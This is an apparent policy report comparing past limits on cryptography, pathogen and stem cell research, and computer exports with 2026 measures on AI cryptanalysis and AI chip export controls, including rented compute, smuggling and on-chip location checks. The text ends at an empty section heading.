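The fullest assessment at the time came from a National Research Council committee whose members included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general. Most members were cleared to hear the secret arguments. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption, and that the issue could be debated without secret information. It recommended relaxing the export limits step by step, but not abolishing them. The committee thought the limits had partly worked, by slowing the spread of strong encryption abroad and so helping American intelligence.

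The committee estimated the lost sales at a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. It also found that the export rule had weakened security inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Many companies did not want to write and support two versions of a product, so they sold Americans the weak version or left encryption out. These losses of sales and security provide little evidence about the effect on invention. Academic cryptography grew throughout the period, so the dispute did not come near the threshold for a sharp loss of research.

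The last of the damage came to light fifteen years after the government abandoned the policy. In the 1990s, engineers had built support for deliberately weak "export" keys into the software that secures web connections, so that American servers could connect to foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed those keys, but few people removed the code. In March 2015, researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft announced a flaw they called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could force many modern browsers and servers to use an export key, then break it with cheap rented computers. More than a third of the servers they counted, including the NSA's public website, still accepted such keys.

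Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a related flaw, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. The export rules were only partly to blame for FREAK, which also depended on programming mistakes in browsers. But both flaws relied on weak keys that engineers had added only because of the rules. The National Research Council could not have included this harm in a 1996 estimate.

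### December 2026

The NSA returned to civilian cryptography when AI systems became good at breaking ciphers. At first, AI companies published what they found. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against a simplified form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Testers could now attack the candidates before everyone depended on them.

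Later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards the US government has adopted. The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They had reported them to the government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

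The statement did not mention any pause in research. A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to the article, the Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He approved of this practice, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime.

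A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) went further, citing two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any important result. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the NSA's legal authority unclear and reported that its directive would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research.

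The NSA answered on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming one when he said on a podcast that the government had correctly decided that it should make such decisions about encryption. There is therefore fairly good evidence for the request, but not for its exact scope. Anthropic published new work on post-quantum ciphers as late as 30 November, so any pause at Anthropic either excluded that work or began after the research was done.

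Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wanted researchers to be careful about revealing an attack on a system in use, since its owners need time to replace it. But she argued that researchers should keep looking for attacks, because people trust a cipher when many experts have tried and failed to break it. Without those attempts, everyone would be less sure which ciphers are safe. She also doubted that anyone could keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser declares that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is long-standing and widely held among cryptographers.

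Her distinction leaves out the danger of theft. If a company discovers an attack and keeps quiet, a spy could still steal it, and only a pause in the research prevents that. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, a long pause would give up most of the lead that made pausing seem useful.

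The Corson panel's fourth condition, that the United States be the only source, looks hard to meet here. At least two companies reached their results independently within months, and they noted in their statement that other countries also have AI laboratories. Still, secrecy about code-breaking has sometimes lasted. In the 1970s, while designing a cipher for the US government, IBM discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew of it and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM strengthened the cipher against the attack without explaining why, and outsiders did not publish the method until about 1990. But only a few dozen people outside government were looking for such attacks then, whereas anyone with a good enough model can look for them today.

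The government has more power over cryptography research than it had in 1977. Inman dealt with mathematicians who needed only paper and a university post. In 2026 the most capable code-breakers are AI models belonging to three American companies, and a request to those companies can stop work that a letter to the IEEE could not. The protections of the 1980s offer little help here, because they cover researchers who want to publish, and the companies had chosen not to. The arrangement is voluntary, as Inman's review was, but the companies have more reason to keep the NSA satisfied. The agency already plays a leading part in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, and its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all of them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

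Outside researchers have less say than they had in the 1970s. Davida could protest because the secrecy order was addressed to him by name. A mathematician whose AI model declines to help with a cipher has no order to contest, and may not know whether the company or the government decided. According to Reuters, officials may even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, after which the cryptographers could no longer read it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects foreign companies to continue the work that Americans are not allowed to do.

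## Biology: rules on pathogen and stem cell research

Governments have had more ways to control biology than cryptography. A biologist who wants to study a dangerous microbe needs a sample, a secure laboratory and a lot of money, while a mathematician can invent a cipher without any of these. In the United States, much of the money for such biological research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The treaty against biological weapons allows peaceful research, so limits on it come mainly from national rules. Since the 1990s, American officials have tried to control who keeps dangerous microbes, what scientists publish about them and which experiments the government pays for.

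### Who may keep a pathogen

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. The supplier became suspicious when Harris telephoned to complain that the vials were late, and police found them unopened in his car. No law had forbidden him to buy them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who helped design the American pathogen controls at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, traces them to this case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*.

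The first controls, in force from 1997, covered only laboratories that sent or received microbes on an official list. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators asked for the names of all laboratories that held the strain, but the government's list of laboratories was probably incomplete, because those that had not sent or received listed microbes since 1997 had never had to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed this gap by requiring everyone who kept a listed microbe to register, admit inspectors and submit staff to security checks. The laws also barred people with serious criminal records, and most citizens of countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, from working with the microbes. By the end of 2012, the programme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

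Dias and colleagues (2010) provide the main evidence on how these laws burden research, including the steep fall in papers per million dollars described earlier. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with federal grants listed in two databases. They also traced who wrote papers together. By most of these measures the field was doing well. It attracted new authors and more institutions, although the team had expected it to shrink to a few large laboratories. Many of the new authors soon left, however, which did not happen among scientists who studied the unregulated bacterium *Klebsiella*. In interviews, scientists said their partnerships had survived but sharing samples had become slow, and nearly all complained about paperwork.

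The shortfall against the *Klebsiella* trend was about a third for Ebola and nearly three-quarters for anthrax, which would have counted as sharp had budgets stayed flat. The rules were probably not the only cause. Morse points out that the study ignored the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories, which *Klebsiella* research seldom needs. The sudden increase in funding probably also lowered the yield, since the most promising projects tend to get funded first. Still, the rules certainly had some cost. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of the affected researchers said they had used research money for required security improvements.

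Nobody knows how much the rules improved safety. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules. Many of the listed microbes also occur in nature, and the anthrax in the 2001 letters apparently came from a federal laboratory, whose staff would have had permission to work with it. In a later survey, 93 percent of researchers still agreed that the government should regulate these microbes. Officials have since reserved the strictest security for the 13 most dangerous microbes.

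### The bird flu papers

A registered laboratory could still do nearly any experiment and publish the results. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections, so a version that spread easily between people could cause a terrible pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

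That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that both papers omit key details. It feared that someone might use the details to create and release a dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals held the papers back while governments and scientists argued. Officials hoped to give the full versions only to people who needed them for public health, but found no workable way to decide who qualified.

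In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's with some revisions, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). According to an NIH statement, the board had also considered unpublished data on the disease and information about security threats. The majority thought that nobody could misuse the results in the near future. The six dissenters disagreed, and CTV News reported that they also doubted the main benefit, which was to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and officials who watched for the published mutations might miss others.

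Dutch officials told Fouchier he still needed an export licence from his own government before he could send the paper to *Science*. The American debate had surprised them, and they thought export law was their only tool, according to a presentation published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

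European export rules exempt basic research, much as American ones do, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to demand the licence. The ruling meant that similar studies in the Netherlands would need one too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court annulled the ruling in summer 2015, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus already had its licence. It did not say whether scientists need a licence to publish.

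The episode delayed two papers by several months but suppressed nothing. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced that they could be made. Anyone who thought the experiments were too dangerous to do at all would have had to act much earlier.

### Control through grants

The NIH had helped pay for both bird flu studies, so the US government could have stayed out of them by declining to fund them. In March 2012 it ordered agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous microbes, and in 2014 it gave universities similar duties. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily.

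The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began sending a special committee proposals for research that might create a pandemic virus. The committee reviewed only a handful. Many critics thought its scope was too narrow, and after 2020 they gained support from people who suspected that covid had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that would cover more microbes and experiments from 6 May 2025. President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before it took effect.

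Trump's order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that give a microbe new and more harmful abilities) and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, told *Reason* (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, 40 projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

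The new rules finally came on 20 July 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They apply to any harmful biological agent, whether or not it is on a list. Federal agencies may not fund research that would, for example, make an agent deadlier or more contagious, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent review body concludes that the ban does not cover it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed research could have such a result, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those who say no. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal grants and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

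The policy only advises journals to consider extra review of such papers. But scientists whose projects go to the review body must agree to a safety plan, which can limit how they share information and require them to warn a publisher in advance. The government can therefore use contracts to get some of the control it could only request in 2011. Purely computational work, including designing new organisms with software, is mostly exempt, though officials will monitor research that combines biology with AI.

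The paused projects could not restart even after the policy came out. NIH said in a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that they would remain on hold until it had issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. The deadlines for these fell in October and November, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

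### What a funding limit did to stem cell research

The August 2001 decision on stem cell funding gives some idea of how such limits affect research. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so doctors hope to use them to repair damaged organs, but obtaining them meant destroying human embryos. Congress had barred federal money for research that did this, and James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who first isolated the human cells in 1998, had used money from a company. President George W. Bush's decision allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing stocks of cells. Scientists could not use the grants to create or study new lines, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones. Private donors and state governments could still fund any of this research.

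Bush's policy was the first to provide federal money for human embryonic stem cell research, yet American scientists fell behind. Furman and colleagues estimate that American output, relative to the rest of the world, was about half the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a clear gap.

Bush's decision cannot explain most of the drop in 2001, because a paper typically appears six months to a year after the work begins. The new administration had frozen grant applications while it considered what to do, and Furman and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may have discouraged scientists. If so, the long wait for the pathogen policy in 2025 and 2026 may have done similar harm, whatever the final rules forbid.

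Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere were still somewhat behind in 2007. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, and within two years donors had given it about $50 million. Harvard had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded, which was easier for a rich university than a poor one. State governments helped less than their promises suggested, since New Jersey, the first state to fund projects, did so only in December 2005. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

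These figures may overstate the loss. They compare the United States with other countries, so faster growth in places such as Israel and Singapore would widen the gap even if Americans did no less work. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem cell research as the control group instead of RNA interference, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because many laboratories worked on both kinds of cell and could move between them.

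A condition on grants binds researchers who need the grants, but not private or foreign research. A president can also remove it without Congress, as Barack Obama did in March 2009. The NIH approved the first new cell lines that December. The rule's narrow reach and easy reversal limited the damage to stem cell research, but they would also make a funding rule a weak way to control AI. Companies pay for most of the leading AI research themselves, so the rule would mainly restrict universities.

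Pathogen researchers may find it harder to work around a funding limit than stem cell researchers did. Donors supported stem cell research because they hoped for cures, and few are likely to be as eager to pay for experiments that could start a pandemic. The 2026 policy is also broader than Bush's. A university that takes federal life science money must report any potentially dangerous experiments that others pay for, and American scientists cannot use federal grants for research in countries on the government's list of concern.

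### When fewer experiments are the aim

Defenders of the pathogen rules think some experiments are better left undone. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the ban a milestone because the forbidden research could endanger American lives. On this view, the rule is meant to reduce such research, so a drop in papers on it shows that the rule is working. The argument is sound for an experiment with a small benefit and a real chance of causing a pandemic, and the six dissenters of 2012 thought Fouchier's might be one. Other scientists think the benefit is greater, and Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for new outbreaks.

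But the defence does not cover safe research that the rules stop by accident. About half of the paused projects were on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen, according to Huxiu. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

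The wording makes her concern plausible, whatever the intention. Scientists have to judge whether experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous result, and they could lose years of funding if they judge wrong. Many will probably avoid experiments that the review body would have allowed. Nobody has yet measured this effect. Doing so would require counting the forbidden experiments separately from harmless work on the same microbes.

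The policy also falls short of what its defenders want. It states that the most dangerous research should not happen anywhere "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, stopping private research would take a new law. A company that has never taken federal money can still do this research if it obeys the rules on listed microbes, though agencies may count that against it in a later grant application.

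## Consumer computers and gaming chips under export control

Conditions on grants barely affect private companies, so a government that wants to slow a rival country's AI developers has to restrict something they buy. The United States restricted exports of fast computers long before anyone trained an AI model on a gaming chip, and its limits repeatedly came to cover products meant for offices and homes.

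### Supercomputers on every desk

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), such machines were rare and nearly all American. Officials worried mainly that the computers could help other countries improve their nuclear weapons. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. It was also stricter for military buyers than for civilian ones in countries such as China, Russia and India, until the government dropped that distinction in 2000.

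| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onwards are for China, Russia and similar countries, and those for 1996 and 1999 apply only to civilian buyers there.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999), Bill Clinton said that common business computers would soon exceed the limits he had set three years earlier. At the time, a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and the Arms Control Association noted that Intel expected to sell chips capable of over 5,000 the following year. The 2002 limit exactly matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel chips. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at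 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

Congress's auditors complained that officials raised the limits to match what was on the market, without working out how much computing power different military uses needed. But limits based on military needs would also have been hard to maintain. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and any office could soon buy something faster. Buyers could also link many permitted computers to do the work of a forbidden one.

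Some buyers broke the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences, and a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. In January 2002 an American official reported a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers. American companies still dominated world sales in 2006. The export limits did no obvious lasting damage to these companies, perhaps because officials kept raising the limits.

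Apple even used the limits in its advertising. When it released the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999, it boasted that the US government had classified the machine as a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* points out that the government had not. One version rated 2,775 MTOPS, above the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. To sell it to civilians there, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department and needed a licence only if an agency objected. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* therefore overstates the restrictions when it says the computer was banned in those countries. Early in 2000, the threshold for both rules rose to 6,500, so they no longer applied to the G4.

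Japan had a similar problem that April, when its trade ministry put Sony's PlayStation 2 under export control. Newspapers explained that the console could process images quickly, as missile guidance systems must. Anyone taking more than $472 worth of such goods out of Japan needed a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The console cost $376, so a traveller taking two without a licence risked up to five years in prison. Within days the ministry had simplified the procedure, and Widescreen Review quoted the trade minister calling the console "a general-purpose product". Sony said it could not weaken its technology just to escape a government control, according to CDRinfo's *Japan to Ease Sony Playstation2 Export Controls* (2000). Nvidia did weaken its technology for that reason two decades later.

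### How the rule on AI chips works

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022 and closed several loopholes a year later, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Since then the rule has used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the largest number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which is the main limit. Multiplying by the number of bits puts chips that calculate with short, imprecise numbers on the same scale as chips that use long ones.

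A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area. It is meant to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine to replace a forbidden one. The old computer limits were open to the same kind of workaround.

Data-centre chips can need a licence well below the 4,800 threshold if they are dense enough. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800. Above 4,800 they need a licence for China, but a special exception lets the maker sell without one if it notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, and the bureau agrees. Most of these more powerful chips are high-end gaming cards.

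### Cards made to fit the limit

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card when the 2023 rule came out, has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market instead of relying on the exception to keep selling the 4090 there. The 4090 D has about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. When the RTX 5090 followed in January 2025, Nvidia gave China a 5090 D with the same graphics cores but 29 percent less AI performance, for a TPP of about 4,750. In April 2025, US officials also began to restrict chips with very fast memory. By August, Nvidia had replaced the 5090 D with a V2 that has slower memory and less of it, 24 gigabytes instead of 32.

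Gamers lose little from these changes. Воробьев (Vorobyov, 2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the V2 about 5 percent slower than the ordinary 5090 at high resolutions and equal to it otherwise, and concluded that the cuts matter mainly for AI. The old MTOPS limits affected every use of a computer alike, but Nvidia can now target AI performance more precisely because its chips do much of their AI arithmetic in dedicated circuits. Chinese gamers' access to the card also depends on their own government, which wants companies to use Chinese chips. After reports that Beijing had banned the V2, the card maker Colorful denied there was a ban, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*.

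Chinese AI companies have also become large buyers of cards that Nvidia designed for other customers. *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they bought more than a million gaming cards and workstation cards, which are made for the desktop computers of people such as engineers and film editors, because China's own AI chip production could not meet demand even after doubling in 2026. In October 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three companies had ordered over three million of a new workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500.

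Chinese companies have together ordered more than six million chips, according to 권 (Kwon, 2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. Nvidia can make at most three million for the whole world in 2027 and has told some customers to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. The company blames the export rules for the rush, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

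It has a point, since the buyers cannot freely get anything better. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its B300 data-centre chip in China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for the older H200. Chinese companies avoided a similar workstation card in 2025 because they considered it too expensive for its speed. Nvidia has since discontinued that card, and its price in China has doubled.

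The companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mostly for inference, which requires chips to exchange less data than training does. But Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that some of them, including ByteDance, have recently found they can train models by linking large numbers of desktop chips. Linking permitted machines also undermined the export limits on computers in the 1990s.

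### What one forecast missed

Before GPT-5 existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, simulated Chinese stockpiling of gaming cards up to 2035 in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* In the baseline scenario, which IAPS thought likely without major policy changes, buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter rules. In the second, they invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS used this scenario as an upper bound and considered it implausible because the bureau would probably step in. In the third, enforcement improves, so buyers get fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

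High-end gaming cards were attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. But IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards were also awkward to fit into data centres, and Nvidia's software licence forbade using them there, though IAPS thought good engineers could manage the practical problems.

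A determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, though better rules and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. IAPS thought such a stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as it expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers, and would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

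Even so, IAPS advised the United States to keep the legal distinction between data-centre chips and others for now, and eventually to replace it with a technical definition. It argued that nobody had proposed a good enough definition, and that chip designers can work around almost any precise one. Nvidia's gaming cards for China support this, since the 4090 D and the 5090 D both came in one or two percent below the limit. IAPS wanted the bureau to watch where gaming cards went, and to refuse the exception to blacklisted companies and to any future card well suited to large AI jobs.

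Demand has since grown much faster than in the baseline scenario. Chinese companies bought as many cards in one year as IAPS expected them to buy in several, and then ordered millions more. The comparison is rough, because these purchases include workstation cards and most of the orders will go unfilled. The price advantage has also shrunk. An RTX PRO 5500 costs about $11,400, within the range Asterisk magazine gave for data-centre chips in 2023.

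IAPS did foresee the reason for the rush, writing that interest in gaming cards would depend largely on whether China could make enough chips of its own. It also warned that chip makers, which usually limit the AI performance of consumer cards to protect sales of expensive chips, might stop doing so if those cards became their only way into the Chinese market. But IAPS wrongly expected purchases on this scale to bring countermeasures quickly. The bureau's latest rule deals mainly with rented chips and does not lower the performance limits that these cards are built to meet.

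### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one in another country over the internet. The bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that sales to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since 2023, wherever the chips go, so a Chinese company could not simply buy chips for a data centre abroad. It could, however, rent chips that someone else owned.

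The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to this in November. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 chips, so the rule spares students and small firms that rent a few. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading customers over several sites.

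The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear that some end up in China, though many American companies there are exempt. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have introduced licensing worldwide and covered some model weights. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had already told its partners abroad to rent most of their capacity to customers from outside China.

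Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. In the best-known estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. The true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Black-market prices provide more recent but indirect evidence. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that banned Nvidia hardware sold in China for up to $1.1 million in June 2026, about twice its original price. By November, Downing reported a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips. Buyers would not pay so much extra if smuggled chips were plentiful. Some banned chips therefore still reach China, but the controls make the best ones scarce and expensive there. The high prices also make smuggling more profitable, which could attract more smugglers.

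### Limits and trackers inside the chip

If inspectors cannot follow every chip, manufacturers might build the restriction into the chip itself. Nvidia tried this for commercial reasons in February 2021, when gaming cards were scarce, partly because people used them to earn, or "mine", the cryptocurrency Ethereum. To leave more cards for gamers, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and it offered miners separate cards without the limit. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several faster cards.

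Miners recovered some of the lost speed within months and nearly all of it by the following year. Some gamers welcomed the attempt, but others objected to paying full price for a card that its maker had deliberately weakened. Cards continued to sell for far more than their official prices. In February 2022 hackers who had stolen files from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limit. Cards became cheap again in 2022 because cryptocurrency prices fell, and in September Ethereum stopped using mining.

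Nvidia controlled both the hardware and the software, and only had to recognise one well-known calculation. A government that wanted to block AI training on gaming cards would have to recognise a much wider range of programs. Many of those programs are legitimate, and newer games use AI to draw their images. The Chinese cards avoid this problem because they are slower at all AI work and have no hidden capacity for a user to unlock.

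Most current proposals require less of the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to ensure that controlled chips can confirm their location. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The check does not reveal what the owner is computing. As introduced, the bill appeared to cover the strongest gaming cards too. It would suit them less well than data-centre chips, which are nearly always online and belong to companies that can answer an official's questions.

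Nvidia has argued that governments should not require secret access or "kill switches", because hackers would find them. The history of weak export keys in web browsers supports that worry, though an attacker could do far less with a location check than with a remote off-switch. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China could be tracked or shut down. A tracker can therefore reduce sales even if it works safely. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their own chips, including their location.

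More ambitious designs would count how much computing a chip has done and stop it at a licensed amount. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure metering would take one and a half to four years to develop and about four more to reach enough chips. Ansari thinks no chip can resist every attack by a state, so he recommends hardware that reveals tampering to an inspector, as the seals on nuclear material do.

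### What the controls have cost

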